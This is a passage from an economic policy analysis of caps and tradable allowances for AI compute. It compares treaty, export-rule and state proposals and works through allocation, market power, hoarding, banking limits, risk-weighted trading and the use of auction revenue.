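Another flaw in the draft treaty is that it defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, while developers train mostly in 16-bit and 8-bit formats. Read literally, the treaty would not count most of the arithmetic in a modern training run. Its parties would review the limits at least once a year, which would let them respond to better algorithms, but companies would have no formula for predicting the next limit.

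The American government came closest to imposing quantity limits with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule exempted close allies and barred countries such as China. It limited each of the roughly 120 countries in between to importing advanced chips equivalent to about 50,000 H100s in total from 2025 to 2027. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double its limit.

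The limit would not have constrained most of those countries, because nobody planned to build data centres on that scale there, but it would have severely constrained a few. In May 2025, Reuters reported a preliminary deal to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, so each year's imports could be ten times the country's standard limit for three years. One company, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, was approaching 1.44 million AI chips in September 2026 (Morales, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*).

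A country that did not need its full limit could not sell the unused part to one that needed more. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count toward the limits, and approved cloud companies had separate, larger limits. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, so the limits provide no evidence of how developers would have responded.

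Recent American proposals limit shares of compute instead of quantities. Larsen and Dean use the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on making models more capable. Their 15% ceiling would at first cut that compute by more than three-quarters. But if the company's total compute grew fourfold a year, 15% of the total would match the original amount after a little over 12 months, which agrees with their own estimate of a one-year delay.

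California may be the first to vote on such a ceiling. Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 in December 2026. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would limit the percentage of compute that the largest developers may use for frontier research from April 2027. It would apply to developers that spent over $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It would also stop them from using a new model in their own research for some time after training it.

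| Proposal | Limit | Would it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Fourfold yearly growth in chips and robots | Only if growth speeds up |
| Draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP per trained system | At once, but total compute stays free |
| AI Diffusion Rule | About 50,000 H100s per country over three years | In a few countries |
| Larsen and Dean | 15% of each company's compute | At once, with less effect as companies grow |

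### Chips already built and the first cap

Companies that have already bought equipment will ask for a generous first cap. Even at $30,000 each, the price of an H100, SpaceXAI's 1.44 million chips would have cost about $43 billion, so a cap that left 24% of them idle would leave more than $10 billion of investment unused. A scheme like Plan A's avoids this by requiring allowances only for new chips. However, it also makes existing chips more valuable and gives companies a reason to build as many as possible before the scheme starts.

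Plan A would strengthen that incentive. If the agreement collapsed, governments would destroy the compute that companies had built after it began, so that nobody could race faster than before. With a 10% chance of collapse each year, a new chip with a five-year life would lose about 18% of its expected working time. Chips from before the agreement would be safe, so buyers would rush to order them once negotiations looked serious.

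Stranded investment should still be a smaller problem for compute than for electricity. A coal plant can run for 40 years, while the stock of AI chips turns over quickly because it is growing fast. If the stock grew fourfold a year, the chips in use today would make up a quarter of it in a year and a sixteenth in two years. A regulator could issue enough allowances to cover all of today's use and still cut deeply into future growth.

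For the same reason, a generous first cap does less damage if the number of allowances is fixed. If uncapped use grows fourfold a year, a cap 20% above current use binds after about seven weeks. The allowances companies could bank by then would cover only about five days of use at the starting rate, whereas Europe's surplus in 2013 covered more than a year of emissions.

A cap that grows with the industry lacks this protection, because it can stay above demand indefinitely. A growth slowdown would also make a small surplus last, as the recession did in Europe. Forecasts can be too high or too low. *A post-COVID-19 economic assessment of the Chilean NDC revision* found that Chile's switch to a fixed emissions target could allow higher emissions than the old target if its economy grew slowly.

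A regulator under pressure from developers should therefore agree to a higher starting cap before it agrees to let the cap grow. It could issue enough allowances for every existing chip, hold that number constant and set a reserve price from the first auction. Developers would then lose little on what they have already built, and they would know before ordering more chips that the auction price of allowances could not fall to zero.

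## Allocating allowances and trading them among a few developers

After fixing the number of allowances, the regulator must decide who receives them initially and whether the recipients pay. In the two-method example, 76 allowances at $30 each are worth $2,280, so a lot of money depends on this decision. The decision can also change how much compute each developer uses, depending on the allocation rule and how many developers trade.

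### Three ways to allocate allowances

The regulator can auction allowances or give them away in one of two ways. Under allocation by past use, often called grandfathering, a company receives γ × H allowances, where H is its use in a baseline period and γ is a fraction that the regulator lowers over time. Under allocation by benchmark, a company receives a standard number of allowances for each unit it produces. For example, a steelmaker might receive enough allowances per tonne of steel to cover 90% of the industry's average emissions per tonne.

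In *Markets in Licenses and Efficient Pollution Control Programs* (1972), David Montgomery proved that in a competitive market the initial allocation of allowances does not affect how many each polluter ends up using. Suppose the regulator in the opening example had given all 120 allowances to North. North would still cut 60 tonnes, because it could sell each allowance it didn't use for $60. It would use 40 allowances and sell the other 80 to South for $4,800, so the allocation would change who pays but not how much each emits.

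The result holds only if companies take the allowance price as given, transaction costs are low, and a company's allocation does not depend on what it does now. Allocating allowances by a benchmark tied to current output violates the last condition.

| Method | Who gains the value of the allowances | Cost of using one more unit of compute | New companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | The government | The full allowance price | Buy on the same terms as everyone else |
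| Free, by fixed past use | Established developers | The full allowance price | Have to buy from their rivals |
| Free, by benchmark and current use | Developers, in proportion to use | The allowance price minus the value of the extra allowances earned | Receive more as they grow |

Companies can raise prices even when their allowances are free. European power companies did this in the early years of the EU's emissions trading scheme, and since 2013 the EU has made most of them buy their allowances.

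Past use is also a poor basis for allocating allowances because the industry is growing so fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. An allocation based on the 2023 figure would have covered about 6% of OpenAI's use two years later.

Countries would face the same choice in an international scheme. *Plan A by AI 2040* finds no obvious way to divide Plan A's caps between the United States and China, and predicts disputes over using either current numbers or population as the basis. For compute, the two bases would give very different shares, because five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies own about 5%, while China has about four times as many people as the United States. Montgomery's result is of little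 help here, because rival governments care who uses the compute as well as who pays for it.

### A benchmark rule that leaves the total open

Bornstein and Bedi would give allowances away by the rule

A = O × B × C

where O is the number of FLOP a company uses for inference, B is a benchmark for energy per FLOP, and C is an "assistance factor", normally 1. The regulator could raise C for a company that runs on hydropower and lower it for one that broke the rules or abused a monopoly.

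A company that uses E units of energy per FLOP needs E × O allowances and receives B × C × O. It has to buy the difference, so at an allowance price of p it pays a net charge of

p × (E − B × C)

for each FLOP. A company exactly at its adjusted benchmark pays nothing, however much compute it uses. A more efficient company earns money on every FLOP.

The table again uses the developer from their theorems, with k = 1 and a running cost of 0.01 per FLOP. The allowance price is 0.01 per unit of energy, and the adjusted benchmark B × C is 1.

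| Energy per FLOP | Use without a scheme | Use with an auction or fixed allocation | Use under the benchmark rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 7.5 | 11.2 |

The efficient developer uses more compute than it would without any scheme. Bornstein and Bedi's proof that allowances reduce compute assumes a fixed allocation, which their rule does not provide.

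The total isn't fixed either, because the regulator issues twice as many allowances if every company doubles its FLOP. The rule therefore limits average energy per FLOP, not total energy or total FLOP. China's carbon market has allocated allowances to power stations in a similar way, so the number of allowances has risen with electricity output.

The rule still fully rewards energy efficiency, because a developer saves the whole allowance price on each unit of energy it saves. This serves part of Bornstein and Bedi's purpose. They also expect the benchmark to fall as companies improve, "thereby reducing the total number of FLOPs used", but this does not follow. If the benchmark and a company's energy per FLOP both halve, its net charge is still zero.

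A stricter benchmark helps only a little. With a benchmark of 0.9, a developer with energy use of 1 would cut its compute by about 5%, compared with 29% under a fixed allocation. Basing O on the average of the previous two years, as the EU does for output, would also help slightly. A developer would then receive the allowances for an extra FLOP today over the next two years. At 10% interest, those allowances are worth 87% as much as if it received them now, so a developer at the benchmark would pay 13% of the full charge.

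The regulator could instead scale all the allocations to fit a fixed cap, but each developer could still increase its share by using more compute. With n identical developers, a developer that used an extra FLOP would get back all but 1/n of the allowances needed to cover it. If there were five, each would pay only a fifth of the allowance price for an extra FLOP, so the price would have to be five times as high to achieve the same cut.

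### Free allowances and relocation

Bornstein and Bedi want free allocation because they fear that developers would otherwise move abroad to avoid the cost. The EU and California give some industries free allowances for the same reason. But free allowances can keep developers in the country only if developers have to stay to receive them.

Suppose an allowance for one unit of compute costs $30 and moving that unit abroad costs $12. A developer that buys its allowances at auction saves $18 a unit by moving. One that receives a fixed number free also gains $18, because it can move and sell the allowance for $30. The developer stays only if its allocation depends on its domestic use, but this also weakens its incentive to use less compute. With 0.6 free allowances for each unit used, the developer pays a net $12 a unit, the most it would pay before moving.

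Bornstein and Bedi's rule would probably prevent relocation, but largely by not charging for compute. Requiring allowances for AI services sold to residents would discourage developers from relocating inference while still charging for compute.

### One dominant trader

In *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984), Robert Hahn found that Montgomery's result no longer holds if one company is large enough to move the price and the others are price-takers. The cap is then met at the lowest cost only if the first allocation gives the large company exactly as many allowances as it would use in a competitive market. If it receives more, it sells too few to keep the price up, and if it receives fewer, it buys too few to keep the price down.

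To illustrate this with the two-method example, suppose one large developer serves half of the 100 units of demand and small developers serve the rest. For each half, the x-th unit of light capacity costs $(9 + 0.6x) to build. In a competitive market, each half would build 20 light units and use 38 allowances, and the price would again be $30.

If the large developer starts with A allowances and uses u, the price that the small developers pay is

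p = 10 + (u − 26)/0.6

so each extra allowance the large developer keeps raises the price by $1.67. Taking this into account, it minimises its cost by using

u = (76 + A)/3

| Large developer receives | It uses | It trades | Price | Wasted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 38 | Nothing | $30 | $0 |
| 56 | 44 | Sells 12 | $40 | $60 |
| 20 | 32 | Buys 12 | $20 | $60 |

In the second row, the large developer sells only 12 allowances, whereas a price-taker would have sold 18. It gains $90 by selling fewer, and the small developers lose $150. The $60 difference is waste, because the small developers build expensive light capacity while the large one leaves cheaper opportunities unused.

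To avoid this, the regulator would have to know in advance how much the large developer would use in a competitive market. An auction has the opposite problem from a generous free allocation. Every developer starts with no allowances, so a large one gains by bidding for fewer of them and lowering the price. A reserve price limits how far it can push the price down.

### Hoarding to exclude rivals

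Hahn's large company only wants to meet the cap cheaply. Walter Misiolek and Harold Elder's *Exclusionary Manipulation of Markets for Pollution Rights* (1989) considers a company that also competes with the other traders for customers. Such a company may buy more allowances than it needs in order to raise its rivals' costs.

In the original example with 76 allowances, withholding six raises the price other developers pay per allowance from $30 to $35. They also have to build 50 light units instead of 40.

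Withholding allowances is rarely profitable as a purely financial trade. A speculator that held 48 allowances would do best to withhold six, but this would raise its revenue only from $1,440 to $1,470. If it held 36 (nearly half the total) or fewer, it would gain nothing by withholding any.

A developer in a race has a much stronger motive to hoard allowances. Buying six at $35 each and leaving them unused costs $210, which may be cheap if it delays a rival's next model. If the developer can bank the allowances, it doesn't lose even the $210, because it can use them later.

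Hoarding clearly defeats Bornstein and Bedi's aim of helping smaller companies. Under Plan A, it has one perverse benefit, because it reduces compute for as long as nobody uses the hoarded allowances.

### How many independent traders there would be

The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates of the compute that five leading developers used at the end of 2025. The ranges around these estimates are wide, especially for Google DeepMind.

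| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 10% |

Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the percentage shares. Here the sum is about 2,200, equivalent to 4.5 equal-sized traders. Under the 2023 US antitrust guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

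These developers do not own most of the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world total.

The traders would also depend on each other. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Google both supplies Anthropic and competes with it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also agreed to rent an entire SpaceXAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A company that sold both chips and allowances could put pressure on a rival by withholding either.

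Coverage therefore matters because it affects how many firms trade. The five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as recommending videos and advertisements. A scheme for high-stakes training, such as Christoph's, might have about five independent traders. One that covered every large American owner or user of AI chips might have about ten large traders and many small ones. Price-taking isn't safe to assume in either case, but the broader scheme would come closer to it.

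The market may also become more concentrated. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers start with 20% of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the total, and reach a share of about 80% within five years. But other companies are still entering. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX joined the ten largest sellers of cloud services for the first time in the third quarter of 2026.

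AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would make all AI research public, so that dozens of companies around the world could catch up with the leaders. If that worked, it would increase competition in the allowance market more than any trading rule would.

### Purchase limits, holding limits and set-asides

Carbon markets already limit large traders. RGGI, for example, does not let any bidder buy more than 25% of the allowances in an auction. If only the five developers in the table took part and each bid for its current share, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would both exceed that limit. The limit would hardly affect them in a broader scheme, since OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's operating compute.

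A purchase limit doesn't stop a company from accumulating allowances through re-trading, so California also limits how many a company may hold. For a yearly cap of 300 million allowances, its formula permits about 9.4 million, or 3%, with an exemption for allowances the company needs to cover its own emissions. An AI scheme would need a similar exemption, but the largest traders would qualify for it and could claim to need allowances for a future training run. The regulator could limit the exemption to audited recent use plus a fixed margin for growth.

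Holding limits also would not prevent the manipulation that Hahn described, because the large developer with 56 allowances uses the ones it declines to sell rather than hoarding them. A better remedy is to make the developer offer all its free allowances at the public auction, give it the proceeds and let it bid like everyone else. California requires this of its private electricity utilities.

Another possible rule, "use it or lose it", would take away unused allowances. Airports apply such a rule to landing slots, and in early 2020 European airlines flew nearly empty planes to keep theirs. A developer could satisfy the rule even more easily by running pointless calculations, and it might also use the compute for something useful to itself but unwelcome to others.

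The regulator can protect newcomers by setting some allowances aside. The American market for sulphur dioxide, which began in 1995, reserved 2.8% of its allowances for yearly auctions and direct sales, partly so that new power stations could obtain them. If a compute regulator set aside 5% of the 76 allowances for newcomers who would not otherwise have taken part, the other developers would share the remaining 72.2 and pay about $33 instead of $30.

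If entrants can resell the allowances set aside for them, the set-aside is in effect a cash grant, and the compute may still go to the largest developer. Banning resale may leave some allowances unused, but the regulator could buy these back before the period ends, at below the market price.

Academics need a different arrangement. Bornstein and Bedi hope that universities and small companies will earn money by selling spare allowances, but their scheme gives allowances only to companies above a FLOP threshold. Most academics would fall below it and have nothing to sell. A start-up just above the threshold would receive few allowances, because the scheme allocates them in proportion to use. Exempting small users would be simpler, and auction revenue could pay for academic compute.

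Newcomers also need chips as well as allowances. Salmon (2025), in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, describes buyers who phone cloud companies for individual quotes and cannot easily compare them. The OneChronos auctions would be combinatorial, meaning that a buyer could bid for alternatives, such as fewer hours on fast chips or more hours on slow ones. The same method could let a start-up bid for chip time and allowances as a package, so it never paid for one without getting the other. Salmon also considers speculators essential for spreading risk, which is probably true in an allowance market too, provided holding limits apply to speculators.

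### Why banking is riskier for compute

A power company that saves a carbon allowance emits a tonne later instead of now. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, so the delay makes little difference to the climate. But a developer that saves compute allowances could use them all on one very large training run.

Suppose a developer receives allowances for 10²⁷ FLOP a year and saves 40% of them for three years. In the fourth year it can use 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a single run. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, this run achieves what would have taken about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the first year.

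The developer would also need enough chips, but it could rent them for a few months. At the rate used earlier for an H100, the data centre that Anthropic agreed to rent could perform roughly 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

| Rule | Effect on a very large run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Allowances expire after a year | Prevents saving, but not buying from others | Price can jump or collapse near the expiry date |
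| Limit on the number banked | Reduces saving | A developer can still combine savings and purchases |
| Saved allowances lose value each year | Removes the gain from waiting for better algorithms | Needs an estimate of efficiency |
| Ceiling on each run | Prevents it directly | A developer may disguise one run as several |

Allowances that expire can leave companies short when demand jumps, as happened in the Los Angeles area's RECLAIM market. Its allowances for nitrogen oxides were valid for only one year, so companies had none saved when power stations ran much harder during California's electricity crisis in 2000. The average price rose about tenfold, and the regulator temporarily removed large power producers from the market. Expiry would also give AI developers a reason to use up spare allowances at the end of the year, since they can nearly always find a use for more compute, whereas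 a power company has no reason to burn extra coal.

After companies hoarded allowances and trading dwindled, South Korea took the milder approach of tying the number a company could bank to the number it had sold. A similar rule for compute would release some hoarded allowances, but it would also reward a developer for selling to whoever was planning the largest run.

Letting saved allowances lose value suits compute better. If efficiency triples each year, the regulator could accept three allowances from last year in place of one from this year. Developers could still cover an unexpected shortage, but would gain no effective compute by waiting. The efficiency estimate would not have to be exact, since an error would affect only saved allowances, not the whole cap.

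None of these restrictions on banking stops a developer from buying its rivals' allowances and using them all in one run. If large runs are the main concern, the regulator needs to limit the compute used in each run, and can then allow some banking. If the aim is to save energy, ordinary banking is fine.

### The highest bidder and the safest user

Trade sends scarce compute to the developer that will pay the most. Christoph argues that this means it goes "to the highest-value uses", but that is true only if that developer's use does no more harm than any other developer's.

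Suppose a careless developer would earn $50 from one more unit of compute, and a careful one would earn $40 after spending $10 on safeguards. The expected harm to others is $25 from the careless developer and $5 from the careful one. Society gains $25 if the careless developer gets the allowance and $35 if the careful one does, but without a risk weight, the careless developer outbids the careful one.

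The American sulphur dioxide market had this problem. A tonne of the gas does more damage where more people live downwind, but power stations traded allowances one for one across the country. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program*, estimated that in 2002 the scheme saved about $200 million compared with a uniform standard. But they also estimated that trading caused over $2 billion more damage to health than if power stations had kept to their own allocations, because allowances moved from the west to the more crowded east.

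A trading ratio can correct this by setting how many of the seller's allowances a buyer needs to emit one tonne. If a tonne does five times as much harm at the buyer's site, the buyer needs five. In the AI example, the careless developer does five times as much harm per unit, so it would need five of the careful developer's allowances for each unit. It would pay up to $10 per allowance, but the careful developer values each at $40, so no sale takes place.

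If the careless developer sold to the careful one instead, each allowance sold would let the careful developer use five units of compute. Expected harm would stay constant, but total compute would rise, which would be unacceptable under Plan A. The regulator could avoid this by never letting a buyer use more compute than the seller gives up. Unlike a risk weight, a ratio applies only to allowances that are traded, so a careless developer with a large free allocation could use it all without penalty.

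Nobody can confidently say that one developer's compute is five times as dangerous as another's. RECLAIM used a simpler rule. Because the wind usually blows pollution inland, coastal plants could buy allowances only from other coastal plants, while inland plants could buy from either zone. A similar rule for AI would let developers that pass a safety standard buy from anyone, and let the others buy only from each other. Evaluators would have to decide which developers pass, but they wouldn't have to estimate the harm per FLOP. But this would split a market of only five or ten traders in two.

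### What to do with the revenue

If the government shared the $2,280 of auction revenue in the two-method example equally among customers, it would return 76% of the $3,000 rise in their bills. People who used much less AI than average would get back more than the rise in their own bills.

Plan A's Citizen's Dividend goes to every American adult. According to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*, the scenario pays out the "majority" of the fees for compute and robots, starting at $45,000 a person in 2032. This amount is consistent with the scenario's other figures. If the American cap quadruples to 80 million robots that year, 60 million are new, and their allowances bring in $12 trillion at $200,000 each. Paying $45,000 to about 270 million adults costs roughly the same. But $12 trillion is well over a third of current annual American output, so the dividend depends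 on the explosive growth that the scenario predicts.

Growiec and colleagues compare the auction and dividend to a capital tax paired with a basic income, and they also model the effect on inequality. Once AI can do all work in their model, almost all income goes to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots. If the government taxes that income at a rate τ and distributes the revenue equally, the variance of incomes falls to (1 − τ)² of its former level, so a 40% tax would reduce it to 36%. A tax on AI software would eventually achieve little, because software's share of income shrinks towards zero in the model.

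The chips and robots would still belong to a small group. Growiec and colleagues therefore see an advantage in "universal basic capital", which gives everyone an ownership share that they cannot sell. They suspect that owners who merely pay a tax would try to evade it or lobby for a smaller basic income.

They do not discuss one limit of the comparison with a capital tax. A company pays only once for the right to build a chip, but it pays a capital tax every year. When the stock of chips grows fourfold a year, three-quarters of it is new, so the difference is small. If growth slowed to 10% a year, only about 9% of the stock would be new, not counting replacements, and the dividend could shrink sharply even though the owners' income did not.

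Christoph would spend the revenue on auditors, evaluation facilities and safety research in countries that lack them. This would cost far less than a national dividend and give those countries a reason to join the scheme and recognise its audits. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, also want AI companies to fund their own oversight, because governments struggle to compete with them for technical staff. They expect a tax to provide a steady income. Auction revenue is less steady because the allowance price can fall to zero when demand is weak, which could leave auditors unpaid just as developers were banking cheap allowances. A fixed fee on large developers would be a safer way to fund the auditors, and auction revenue could fund everything else.

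A government that depends on the revenue may also come to prefer the cap that raises the most money. In the two-method example, revenue rises as the regulator tightens the cap from 100 units, peaks at about $2,610 at 56 units, and then falls. The treasury and the regulator would both favour tightening the cap to 56 units. Any further cut would reduce the dividend, so voters who relied on the payments would have a reason to oppose it.
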